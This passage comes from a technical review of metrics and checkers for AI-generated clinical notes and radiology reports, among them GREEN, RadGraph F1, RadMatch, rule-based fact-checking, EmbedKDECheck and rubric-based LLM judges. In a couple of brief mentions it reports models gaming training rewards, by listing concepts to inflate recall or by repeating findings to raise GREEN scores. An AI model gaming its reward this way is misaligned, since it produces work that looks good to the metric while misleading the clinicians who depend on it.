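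Those figures compare averages for whole systems. Suppose a metric's score for one note is typically off by 10 points in either direction because of wording or other factors unrelated to quality. If those errors are independent, the average over 100 notes is typically off by only about 1 point (10/√100). A real difference of 5 points between two systems would then be clear from their averages, while the same difference between two notes would be hard to detect. The team warns that agreement on individual notes may be weaker. Its two measures are also related, since an LLM wrote the reference notes for Concept F1 and another LLM did the judging.

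*Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, from May 2026, found the same pattern using 25,200 human annotations of answers that 28 AI systems gave to patients' questions. BERTScore, which compared these answers with clinicians' answers, was a good substitute for human raters when ranking the systems on whether they answered the question. Such a ranking helps a hospital choose between products, but it doesn't show whether a particular note is safe for a clinician to sign.

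Training a system directly on Concept F1 also risks teaching it to raise its recall by listing every plausible concept. The challenge team trained its model this way and checked for the problem. The model's notes stayed at average length, just under 300 words, and their concept precision remained higher than their recall. Together these figures showed that the model had not resorted to listing, which recall alone could not have shown.

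### RadGraph F1 and GREEN

The test in radiology is more direct, because researchers have scored the same reports with entity matching and with LLM judges, then compared both sets of scores with radiologists' error counts.

RadGraph F1 extends concept matching to the relations between concepts. A trained extractor finds two kinds of entity, anatomy and observations, and the relations between them. "Small left pleural effusion" might give four entities (small, left, pleural, effusion) and three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and the effusion is located at the pleura. If the generated report puts the effusion on the right, three of the four entities and two of the three relations still match. A concept list without sides would miss this error altogether. RadGraph F1 penalizes it, but the score, an average of 0.75 for entities and 0.67 for relations, is still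 0.71.

GREEN uses a language model instead. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 list the errors in 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller model, based on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, to produce the same kind of list. It compares a generated report with a radiologist's report and counts six kinds of error:

- a finding that the reference doesn't contain
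- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

The model labels each error as clinically significant or not and explains it in a sentence. The GREEN score is the number of matched findings divided by the sum of matched findings and significant errors. Six matches and two significant errors give 6/8, or 0.75. Ostmeier and colleagues run the model without random sampling, so it returns the same output each time, unlike many LLM judges.

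Repetition can inflate the score. If a report repeats its findings and the model counts each repetition as a match, six matches become twelve and the score rises to 0.86 with the same two errors. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which developers used GREEN as a training reward and ended up with reports as much as 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

### Agreement on ReXVal

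The shared test is ReXVal, which has 50 chest X-ray cases, each with a radiologist's report and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates using the same six categories.

Ostmeier and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the metric and the radiologists. Tau is the share of report pairs that both rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.57 means that they agree on about 78% of pairs.

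| Metric | Kendall's tau with radiologists' total error count |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| GREEN's own error count | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's error count | 0.79 |
| One radiologist with another | 0.81 |

RadGraph F1 agrees with experts barely more than ROUGE-L, which only compares word order. GREEN agrees with them a little more than RadGraph does, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.56 to 0.69 for GREEN, 0.49 to 0.63 for RadGraph). The paper's running text also gives a lower figure for RadGraph, 0.47, which would widen its gap with GREEN.

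The language model has its clearest advantage when it simply counts errors. Part of this advantage arises because the radiologists also counted errors, whereas the GREEN score divides by the amount of correct content. It is also hard to tell how close 0.79 is to the level of agreement between radiologists, because the paper reports that agreement as 0.81 in its table but as 0.48 to 0.64 in its text for the same examples.

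A total can be good even when the counts behind it are wrong. Measured against the average radiologist, GREEN's accuracy was 0.34 for the number of false findings and 0.38 for the number of missing ones. The model can still rank two reports correctly when it has miscounted both.

Ostmeier and colleagues also asked two radiologists which of two reports they preferred. When asked the same question directly, GPT-4 agreed with them only 23% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers applied the GREEN formula to GPT-4's list of errors, and was 62% with the smaller GREEN model. The sample was small, but it suggests that the output requested from a judge matters as much as the choice of model.

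### Retests on the same radiograph

*RadRef* (2026) shows a flaw in the way people used ReXVal. When all 200 reports are pooled, report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with the radiologists' error count, compared with 0.57 for RadGraph F1. Complicated X-rays lead to long reports with many chances for error, so a metric can do well just by giving low scores to complicated cases.

The fix is to compare only reports on the same radiograph. This is similar to paired discrimination, except that the two reports differ in many ways and *RadRef* leaves out ties. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly.

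| Metric | All errors | False findings | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 73.9% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| RadGraph F1 | 65.3% | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| CheXbert F1 (fixed list of conditions) | 59.3% | 56.2% | 63.6% |

RadGraph F1 is no better than chance at identifying which of two reports on the same image leaves more out, though it has some ability to identify the one with fewer false findings. GREEN does better in every column but still gets about three in ten omission pairs wrong.

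The selection of the reports may have made the test harder for RadGraph F1. *CRIMSON* (2026) notes that each of the four candidate reports for a case was chosen because it scored highest on a particular metric, and one of those metrics was RadGraph. Half of the six possible pairs for each X-ray therefore include a report chosen for its high RadGraph score, which makes that score a less reliable sign of quality. GREEN was not used to select reports.

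*CRIMSON* repeats the test, counting only clinically significant errors. RadGraph F1 reached a tau of 0.59 on the candidates chosen by RadGraph and 0.64 on those chosen by BLEU. These results look better, but each group contains one candidate per X-ray, so every comparison is between different patients and the problem of complicated cases remains.

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared four LLM-based metrics on reports from several kinds of scan and found GREEN the most robust, ahead of newer metrics designed for chest X-rays. It also introduces another judge, VERT, whose correlation with radiologists was up to 26% higher than GREEN's.

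All of this concerns radiology reports, which are short and share a fairly standard vocabulary. Readers can find a comparison for visit notes in *Measuring the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, July 2026), a systematic review and benchmark of evaluation methods by Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite.

### One missing allergy

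Even a metric with perfect extraction and matching would have trouble with severity. Imagine a reference note with 40 concepts and three generated versions of it:

| Generated note | Concept F1 |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the penicillin allergy | 0.987 |
| Leaves out a mild sore throat | 0.987 |
| Keeps every fact, but words four of them in a way the matcher doesn't recognise | 0.900 |

The first note could lead to a dangerous prescription, but it scores the same as the second and higher than the third, which has no errors. Averaging over a test set makes the error even harder to see. If 10 notes out of 500 leave out an allergy and everything else is perfect, the mean F1 falls from 1 to 0.9997, which still rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places.

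A score calculated as a proportion can stay high despite a significant error, even when a language model does the scoring. For example, the GREEN formula gives 0.975 for a report with 39 matched findings and one significant error.

RadMatch, by Corbière and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Raidium, reports a count instead. It returns to matching individual findings, but uses an LLM (Gemma 4 31B in the main tests) to split both reports into findings and pair those that describe the same thing. Fixed rules then compare whether each finding is normal or abnormal and which side of the body it is on, while the LLM compares details such as severity and location. Ge and colleagues' checker ignored these kinds of detail.

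Each finding also gets one of four levels of urgency, and the main score is the number of errors above the lowest level. In one example from the paper, the doctor had ordered the scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The generated report never mentions embolism, changes "moderate pulmonary edema" to "no pulmonary edema", and adds a pneumonia. RadMatch counts three significant errors. The missing "no pulmonary embolism" gets the highest level because it answers the doctor's question. The report also describes long-standing spinal wear as worsening when it is stable in the reference, but that error doesn't count towards the score.

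Radiologists who audited RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. The 93.6% is a measure of precision, so it doesn't show how many errors RadMatch missed.

Deciding which errors are significant is hard for people too. For a new set of CT reports, Corbière and colleagues had a language model plant errors that were all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists read the reports without knowing what had been planted. They logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them as significant.

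## Logical rules and embedding outliers as detectors

Ge and colleagues' Concept Checker misses a changed dose or a dropped "no" because it compares only the names of concepts. RadMatch compares such details, but it needs an LLM to read both reports. Running an LLM on every note costs money, and a hospital without the hardware for a large model has to send patient data to an outside company. Two checkers from 2025 are meant to avoid these problems. One adds logical rules to concept matching, and the other, EmbedKDECheck, looks for words in the source that have no close match in the summary.

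### Turning a summary into propositions

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*, by Musarrat Zeba, Abdullah Al Mamun and colleagues, describes a rule-based module that checks hospital discharge summaries against the patient's record. The researchers generated the summaries with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that they trained further on MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records.

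The module breaks both texts into atomic facts, which the researchers call propositions. Each has four parts:

p = (e, a, v, t)

Here e is the entity, such as a drug or diagnosis; a is the attribute, meaning the kind of statement, such as a prescription or measurement; v is the value; and t is the time. For example, "Discharged on metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" becomes (metoprolol, prescription, 25 mg twice daily, discharge).

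To fill in the four parts, the module splits the text into sentences and runs a concept extractor, which maps each entity to a standard vocabulary such as SNOMED CT or RxNorm. It takes the attribute from phrases like "diagnosed with" or "started on", the value from the words around the entity, and the time from dates, phrases such as "on day 2", and the admission and discharge times.

The module then pairs each summary proposition with one from the record. It embeds the propositions with BioClinicalBERT and Sentence-BERT, two small language models that produce embeddings rather than text, and picks the record proposition with the highest cosine similarity. Ge and colleagues used a similarity cutoff of 0.8 to decide whether two concepts matched, but this module uses similarity only to pair the propositions and applies the rules to decide whether they match.

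*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can get a high similarity score. The high score helps in this module because the statements must be paired before a rule can compare them.

### Six checks

In the formulas below, p is a proposition in the summary and p′ is the corresponding proposition in the record, whose parts are e′, a′, v′ and t′. The numbers 1 and 2 distinguish two propositions.

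| Check | Fails when | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | e = e′ and a = a′, but v ≠ v′ | Creatinine of 1.2 in the summary, 2.1 in the record |
| Negation | e = e′ and a = a′, but neg(p) ≠ neg(p′) | "No pneumonia" in the summary, "treated for pneumonia" in the record |
| Temporal | t₁ < t₂ in one text but not in the other | The summary puts removal of the breathing tube before a ward transfer, the record puts it after |
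| Implication | a₁ ⇒ a₂, but the summary has a₁ without a₂ | Pneumonia with no antibiotics |
| Mutual exclusivity | a₁ and a₂ can't both be true, but t₁ = t₂ | Nil by mouth and eating normally on the same day |
| Presence | The record has a key (e′, a′) that the summary lacks | The summary never mentions a course of antibiotics |

A summary proposition that passes every applicable check gets the label "supported". Any failure makes it "not supported".

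Suppose a record reads: "Community-acquired pneumonia, treated with ceftriaxone for five days. CT: no pulmonary embolism. Chronic kidney disease. Discharged on metoprolol 25 mg twice daily." A model summarises it as: "Pneumonia, treated with ceftriaxone for five days. CT showed pulmonary embolism. Discharged on metoprolol 50 mg twice daily."

| Record | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, diagnosis | The same | Passes. Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic, so the implication rule is satisfied too |
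| Ceftriaxone, treatment, five days | The same | Passes |
| Pulmonary embolism, CT finding, absent | Pulmonary embolism, CT finding, present | Negation check fails |
| Metoprolol, prescription, 25 mg twice daily | Metoprolol, prescription, 50 mg twice daily | Numerical check fails |
| Chronic kidney disease, diagnosis | Nothing | Presence check fails, if this counts as a key diagnosis |

The module catches all three errors, and a clinician can look up the reason for each flag in one line of the record. Concept matching without these details would have caught only the kidney disease.

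In a real record, if the patient came in on 50 mg of metoprolol and the doctors cut the dose to 25 mg, both doses appear. The wrong summary ("discharged on 50 mg") may then be matched to the admission dose. The values would agree, so the summary would pass the numerical check. The temporal check compares the order of events, so it may fail to detect that the summary gives the admission dose as the discharge dose.

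The module may also miss a purely invented fact. If the summary adds gout, the module still finds the nearest proposition in the record, perhaps the one about kidney disease. The entities differ, so the numerical and negation checks don't apply. Zeba and colleagues say that a supported proposition must be "aligned" with the record, but they give no minimum similarity, so it is unclear what would stop the module from accepting the gout as supported.

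### Detecting negation

The negation check also depends on the software interpreting each negation correctly. The module looks for cues such as "no", "denies", "without" and "ruled out". This approach goes back to NegEx, a 2001 program that uses simple search patterns to find such cues near a clinical concept.

The difficult part is deciding which words a negation applies to. In "no cough, but fever since Monday", the "no" applies to the cough, not the fever. The rules in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) extend a negation across a clause until a semicolon or a contrast word. They also cover phrases such as "lungs are clear", which rule out disease without a negative word.

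Rules like these work well on the kind of text they were developed for. In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) ran one version of NegEx on four collections of medical text. Its F1 was 95.3% on the NegEx test set, which comes from the University of Pittsburgh hospitals where the original NegEx was developed, and 82.1%, 71.3% and 62.3% on the other three. The researchers had given the program the correct concepts, so extraction errors can't explain the drop.

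They found no single cause. One difference was how the annotators treated words that contain their own negation, such as "afebrile" (without fever). Software trained on examples from the same collection did much better in most cases. On the collection where NegEx scored 62.3%, the trained software scored 93.5%, compared with 79.0% when the researchers trained it only on the other three collections.

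That result is a reason to be cautious about newer high scores. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.970 for negation with 122 trigger patterns, but the test had only 189 mentions, all from the 43 patients in its own benchmark. Other languages need their own rules. *SIFR annotator*, which adapts the ConText negation rules to French, reports F1 scores between 83.7% and 86.3%.

Language models don't automatically do better. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, compared several methods on findings that a note says are absent. NegEx scored 0.897, GPT-4o scored 0.891, and a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B that the researchers had trained on the same dataset scored 0.975. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells clinical language software. They had to disguise the medical terms before sending the text to GPT-4o, which may have lowered its score, and GPT-4o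 is much older than the best models of December 2026. In *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, however, an LLM classifier beat the rule-based negation component of medspaCy.

A fact-checker has to interpret negation in both the record and the summary, so it has two chances to make an error. Suppose the software interprets 95% of statements correctly and its errors in the two texts are independent. It would then misread exactly one side of 9.5% of the pairs that agree (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and report a false contradiction in each. The real figure should be lower when the summary copies the record's wording.

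### Results on 3,786 propositions

Zeba and colleagues tested the module on 104 discharge summaries, which yielded 3,786 propositions. Two doctors, with ten and eleven years of experience, validated the results. The paper describes a clinician reviewing propositions that the module had already labelled, and seeing the labels may have biased the doctors towards agreeing with them.

The headline figures are a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, but these treat "supported" as the result to be found. They measure how well the module recognises correct facts. The counts for errors follow from the published figures:

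| | Module flags it | Module passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported (944) | 656 | 288 |
| Supported (2,842) | 502 | 2,340 |

The detection rate for unsupported facts is therefore 69.5%, the false-alarm rate is about 18%, and only 57% of the flags are correct. For an average summary, the clinician would get 11 flags, about five of them wrong, and nearly three errors would go unflagged. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* warns of a "cry-wolf" effect, in which clinicians lose trust in alerts, when up to 40% of highlighted terms are false positives, and the share here is 43%.

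The module's accuracy of 79.1% is also only four percentage points above the 75.1% that a program would score on this test set by passing every claim. Zeba and colleagues compare their result with 78.6% for Claude 2, a 2023 model, combined with a fact-checking method called DOSSIER. But that figure comes from earlier work, and accuracy depends on how many claims in a test set are wrong, so a difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence that either method is better.

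The researchers also removed the checks one at a time. Without the numerical check, precision fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which makes sense because wrong values would pass as supported. But recall also fell, from 0.82 to 0.66, which doesn't fit the method as described. If a proposition has to pass every check, removing one can only let more propositions through, so recall can't fall. The software may combine the checks in some other way, which makes it hard to tell what each rule contributes.

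### Errors the rules can't judge

The test did not measure how many omissions the presence check finds. All 3,786 propositions came from the summaries, so a diagnosis left out of a summary had no proposition to count.

Someone also has to decide which facts are "key". A fixed list could include every long-term diagnosis, but a fact's importance depends on the patient. A mildly raised potassium level that may not matter in one summary may be essential in another if the patient is going home on a drug that raises it further.

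The other rules have similar limits. Viral pneumonia often needs no antibiotics, so "pneumonia ⇒ antibiotics" would flag a correct summary of such a case. A strict comparison of values and units would flag "0.5 g" and "500 mg" as a mismatch unless the software converts them. The numerical check gives the same failure for a heart rate that is off by one beat as for a tenfold overdose of insulin. None of the six rules specifically checks the side of the body or whether a condition belongs to the patient or a relative.

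Still, this design suits serious errors that barely change the wording, such as a changed dose, because it compares the numbers themselves. The test used naturally occurring errors, so it probably included some of this kind. But the results aren't broken down by type or severity, so the 288 missed errors could be mostly harmless details, or they could include wrong doses.

### Word embeddings and empty regions

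EmbedKDECheck checks only for omissions. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues built it for French hospitals, where privacy rules often make outside cloud services impractical (*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, 2025). It uses no medical rules or list of key facts.

Its embeddings combine two older methods, Word2Vec and FastText. Word2Vec learns a word's embedding from the words that often appear near it. FastText also uses pieces of words, so a rare or misspelled term can still get a sensible embedding. The researchers tuned both on 32 million words of medical text from the hospital they worked with.

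The checker places every word of the summary as a point in space, after reducing the number of dimensions to make the calculation more stable. It then uses **kernel density estimation** to measure how crowded each part of the space is. The method puts a small hill over each summary word and adds the hills together. Where the summary has several related words, the hills merge into high ground, and where it has nothing, the ground is almost flat. As a formula, the height at point x is

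f(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the n summary words and K is the bell-shaped curve that forms each hill. A setting called the bandwidth controls the width of the hills. Wide hills smooth over small gaps, while narrow ones pick up small omissions but also more noise.

Each source word then gets an omission score, which is the lowest height at any summary word divided by the height at the source word. For example, in a one-dimensional space with a bandwidth of 1 and summary words at positions 1, 2 and 3, the lowest height at a summary word is 0.232. A source word at position 2 has a height of 0.294 and scores 0.79, while one at position 6 has a height of 0.0015 and scores about 152. The highest word score is the summary's score, and the checker reports an omission if that score passes a chosen threshold. The words with the highest scores indicate what may be missing.

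In one of the researchers' examples, a model shortens "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection" to "The patient underwent surgery". The words "hepatectomy" and "infection" fall in empty regions, so they get high scores.

But suppose the summary said, "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed postoperative infection." Every source word except "no" would exactly match a word in the summary. "No" is so common that a longer summary would probably contain it somewhere else, and then no source word would be an outlier.

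A changed dose could go undetected in the same way, as could a missing penicillin allergy if the summary mentions other antibiotics and another allergy. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) points out that the training of general-purpose embeddings doesn't specify how much a wrong side, severity or measurement matters clinically. Embedding outliers can also cause false alarms. If a report mentions that the patient keeps pigeons, the word's embedding may be far from everything in the summary and trigger a flag, even if the pigeons are unrelated to the illness.

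### Results against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To build a test set, Oukelmoun and colleagues started with 50 anonymised reports and had GPT-4-32K write 15 variants of each. After discarding the short ones, they had 674 reports averaging 353 words. GPT-4-32K then wrote two summaries of each report, one from the full text and one from a copy with about half the sentences randomly removed.

Two surgeons checked 90 of the pairs without seeing the labels. They judged whether a summary was complete with 95% accuracy and a kappa of 0.82, but were close to chance when judging whether a person or a model had written the report. They rated 93% of the complete summaries as good and found a critical omission in 2%.

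The researchers compared EmbedKDECheck with four other methods. SelfCheckGPT has a model write eight more summaries of the same report and measures how much the original summary differs from them. ChainPoll prompts a model to reason step by step and then judge whether the summary leaves out anything important. G-Eval also prompts for reasoning, followed by a completeness score from 1 to 3. The version of GPTScore in this test only compares the embeddings of the report and the summary.

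| Method | Detection rate | Precision | Estimated computing, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1,545 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8,804 |
| ChainPoll, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.67 | 771 |
| ChainPoll, GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 4,404 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.46 | 514 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 2,936 |
| GPTScore | 0.80 | 0.79 | 2.14 |
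| EmbedKDECheck | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

EmbedKDECheck balanced precision and recall best, with an F1 of 0.91 compared with 0.85 for SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4. The LLM judges missed almost nothing but flagged many complete summaries.

By these estimates, G-Eval with GPT-4 needs about 27,000 times as much computing as EmbedKDECheck. The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but EmbedKDECheck needs only 2.4 GB of memory and no graphics processor, and training it took 95 minutes on a laptop chip.

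The accuracy comparison is less reliable. The researchers tuned EmbedKDECheck's threshold and other settings on 80% of the same synthetic dataset, while the LLM judges were given general instructions. The LLMs were also 2023-era models, far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

It isn't clear which summaries the scores cover. The paper describes a test set with equal numbers of complete and incomplete summaries, but also says that the metrics come from the pairs the surgeons checked. The result for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 Turbo can't come from a balanced set, because a detection rate of 0.98 with a precision of 0.46 would mean more false alarms than there were complete summaries.

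Thresholds may also fail to carry over to other text. Frias adjusted a similarity check to allow for shared wording and then fixed its settings. The check's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on altered text) was 0.75 on one set of texts but 0.53, close to guessing, on another set written separately.

### One missing sentence

The biggest problem is that the planted omissions are so large. Removing half of a 353-word report takes out roughly 175 words, often including whole topics, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for empty regions. A summary of half a report is also likely to be shorter, so word count alone might separate many of the pairs, much as report length nearly matched RadGraph F1 on the pooled radiology reports. The comparison didn't include a word count.

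Oukelmoun and colleagues removed so much on purpose, because when they removed less, the resulting omissions were often minor or absent, which made the labels less reliable. They acknowledge that the checker may struggle with subtle omissions. But an AI scribe is much more likely to drop one sentence than half the consultation, and that sentence could be as short as "allergic to penicillin". To test whether EmbedKDECheck would catch that omission, someone would have to remove only that sentence from a report and see whether the summary's score rises.

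## Style critiques and rubrics applied by an LLM

A dialogue can contain every fact in an ambulance report and still sound nothing like people talking. Fixed rules are poor at detecting this, so some developers have an LLM judge assess the text against a rubric. Developers now also use rubrics for whole clinical notes and medical answers, but a high score can be mistaken for evidence that the facts are right.

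### EMSDialog's Style Checker

Ge and colleagues use an LLM judge, the Style Checker, alongside the concept matching in the last stage of generating their ambulance dialogues. They give it the dialogue, the ambulance report, realistic example dialogues, and a rubric written by an ambulance expert. Most of the rubric is about how crews and patients talk. For example, medics ask permission before shining a light in someone's eyes, and the lead medic's partner reports vital signs one at a time. The judge either passes the dialogue or returns a numbered list of critiques with proposed changes, which another LLM role uses to revise the text.

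The researchers checked the critiques by hand for the same 43 cases as in their concept tests. They counted a critique as correct if it identified a real violation of the rubric, and 77.02% did. The other 23% fell into three groups:

| Problem with the critique | Share of wrong critiques | Share of all critiques | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 56.9% | 13% | The judge criticised the partner for reporting vital signs, which the rubric allows |
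| Real violation, wrong rule | 27.3% | 6% | The judge objected to "You're having an allergic reaction to peanuts, right?" but cited the rule on vital signs, not the one against leading questions |
| Invented rule | 15.8% | 4% | The judge required the dispatcher to give exact scene details in the first turn, which is not in the rubric |

About 83% of the critiques pointed to a real problem, including those that cited the wrong rule. But a wrong citation can still lead to a bad revision. In the peanut example, the model might space out the vital signs and leave the leading question unchanged. The invented rules are hallucinations by the checker, and they could make the model rewrite a passage that had nothing wrong with it.

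Ge and colleagues did not measure recall, because they had no complete list of the violations in each dialogue.

### Realistic speech and correct facts

An ambulance report might give a blood pressure of 90/40 while the partner in the dialogue says, "Blood pressure's 140 over 90." The line satisfies the style rules because the right person is reporting one vital sign in natural words, but the reading is dangerously wrong.

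The Style Checker's prompt includes an instruction to look for invented facts, so it might catch this error, but Ge and colleagues give no separate result for factual critiques. In dialogues made with only the Style Checker, LLM judges rated 90.35% of utterances as realistic, almost the same as in the finished EMSDialog. However, these dialogues matched the reports less closely than those made with only the Concept Checker.

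The human ratings separate realism from accuracy more clearly, because the more realistic dialogues had a larger share of unsupported utterances. An ambulance professional judged whether each utterance sounded natural and whether the report supported it. The professional rated 35.42% of utterances from NoteChat, the earlier dialogue generator, as realistic and 95.23% as supported. For dialogues generated from a prompt with an example and reasoning steps, the figures were 78.23% and 87.08%.

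The LLM judges, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B, rated 78.48% of NoteChat's utterances as realistic, more than twice the human expert's figure. NoteChat came last of the six methods on realism in the expert's ratings and second in the LLMs' ratings. For each of the other five methods, the expert's and LLMs' figures differed by at most 10 percentage points.

Part of this gap could arise because the expert rated 43 cases while the LLMs rated the full set. Another possible reason is that the LLM judges saw one utterance at a time, while the expert had read the whole dialogue. NoteChat's utterances average 18 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 6 in real ambulance dialogues. A medic could say one long, tidy sentence, but a dialogue made of 180 of them doesn't sound like an emergency. Both LLM judges agreed with the expert less on realism than on safety, speaker roles or factual support.

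### A checklist built from clinicians' feedback

The EMSDialog rubric reflects its expert writer's view of good dialogue. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) instead built their rubric from clinicians' comments on notes by a commercial AI scribe. The researchers all worked or interned at Abridge, which sells an AI scribe.

They had written feedback and star ratings from over 21,000 patient encounters. About 7,700 of the comments concerned the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the diagnosis and the planned tests and treatment. The researchers turned these comments into a checklist in four steps:

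1. GPT-4o read the comments in batches and wrote 97 yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" meant a good note.
2. Merging near-duplicates and dropping questions that didn't apply to every visit, or that required other sections of the note, left 50.
3. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote ten passing notes so that they should fail. The researchers dropped ten questions because the LLM judge failed fewer than 70% of the rewritten notes.
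4. From the remaining 40, a search program picked 25 that covered most of the feedback with little overlap.

A note's score is the share of the 25 questions that the judge answers "yes". The paper doesn't name the judge model. For comparison, the researchers used ten questions that an LLM wrote without seeing any feedback.

Zhou and colleagues tested the checklist against clinicians' preferences using 109 pairs of assessment-and-plan sections. At least two of the company's clinical experts had agreed on which section in each pair was better. The preferred sections scored higher on average with the 25 questions, and the difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05). The difference was not significant with the ten comparison questions. The researchers don't report how often the preferred section in a pair got the higher score, and a small average difference can be significant even if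 the other section scores higher in many pairs.

The checklist predicted whether a user had given one star or five with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the ten questions. Guessing one star every time would also be 62% accurate, since 1,113 of the 1,793 ratings were one star. The prediction used the questions that each user's comment touched on, so it doesn't show whether a judge reading the note could predict the rating.

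In another test, the researchers damaged good notes by deleting, shuffling or repeating sentences, or by adding errors. Scores fell by an average of 2.30 on the 25-question checklist and 0.91 on the ten-question one. If these figures count failed questions, the damaged notes failed about an additional 9% of the questions on each checklist, and the longer one seemed more sensitive only because it had more questions.

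Clinicians also comment only on errors they notice. If an AI scribe invents a normal heart examination and the doctor signs the note without spotting it, the error never becomes feedback. Most of the final questions are broad. One is whether the drug names, doses and frequencies are all accurate. It doesn't include the correct doses, so the judge has to find every drug in the transcript and compare it with the note.

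### Planted errors in medical answers

In *When Rubrics Fail* (September 2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer contains a clinically important error. The answers were to medical questions, so there was no source text to check them against. They call a convincing but medically incorrect answer a "hallucination", and the 13 types of error they planted include wrong doses and omissions.

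The questions came from three sets that have their own rubrics. HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, both from OpenAI, have criteria written by physicians, while LiveMedBench uses real cases from the internet. OpenAI's o3 answered each question. For each type of error, two other models had to agree that it could apply to the answer. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite then planted one error and left the rest of the text unchanged. A program limited the size of the edit, and an LLM judge confirmed that the error was present and could affect the patient's diagnosis or care.

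Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, also checked a sample of 117 pairs, two reviewers to a pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error could change the diagnosis or management. For wrong doses and thresholds, such as a blood pressure target, every reviewer said so.

The LLM judge then scored the original and altered answers separately against the question's rubric:

| Question set | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired discrimination |
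|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

In all three sets, most planted errors did not change the score. HealthBench Professional did little better than guessing, probably in part because it averages only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

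The judge was GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and LiveMedBench, and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. Both models are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Newer judges did only slightly better on a second version of the HealthBench test, in which another model had planted the errors. Paired discrimination was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What adding criteria did

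In HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their paired discrimination was no better. The original answer won 88% of the untied pairs on questions with 2 to 6 criteria and 68% on questions with 16 to 31. If a criterion is unrelated to the error, any difference between the two answers' scores on it is noise, which can favour either answer. When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers again on another day, 13% of the pairs had a different outcome.

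Farrow and colleagues also tried criteria that described each type of error, such as recommending the right treatment at the wrong dose. The next table compares these criteria with HealthBench's own rubrics. The middle column shows how many altered answers a panel of three LLMs judged to have no question-specific criterion about the changed content.

| Planted error | Paired discrimination, original rubric | No criterion on the changed content | Caught by a criterion describing the error type |
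|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 0.85 | 24% | 43.6% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.77 | 45% | 61.8% |
| Omission | 0.62 | 35% | 2.2% |
| Wrong dose | 0.54 | 72% | 30.8% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.52 | 88% | 16.7% |
| Invented study or guideline | 0.52 | 95% | 90.6% |

The original rubrics worked best on errors their writers could anticipate. A doctor writing criteria for a question about chest pain will probably include advice to seek urgent care, but is less likely to list the correct dose of every drug an answer might mention.

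The wording of a criterion matters a lot for catching omissions. If it names a required step, such as tapering a drug before stopping it, the judge only has to look for that step. With a general criterion about missing a critical step, the judge first has to work out which steps are required. GPT-4.1 caught only 2.2% of the omissions with the general criterion.

The 90.6% for invented studies is misleading. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and GPT-4.1 still flagged 29 of the 30. It called one study fictional on the grounds that its date was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it flagged eight out of ten. The judge seems to have reacted to the presence of a citation. That would also explain why it flagged so few of the original answers, if they rarely cited studies this way.

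### When a rubric item can catch a wrong fact

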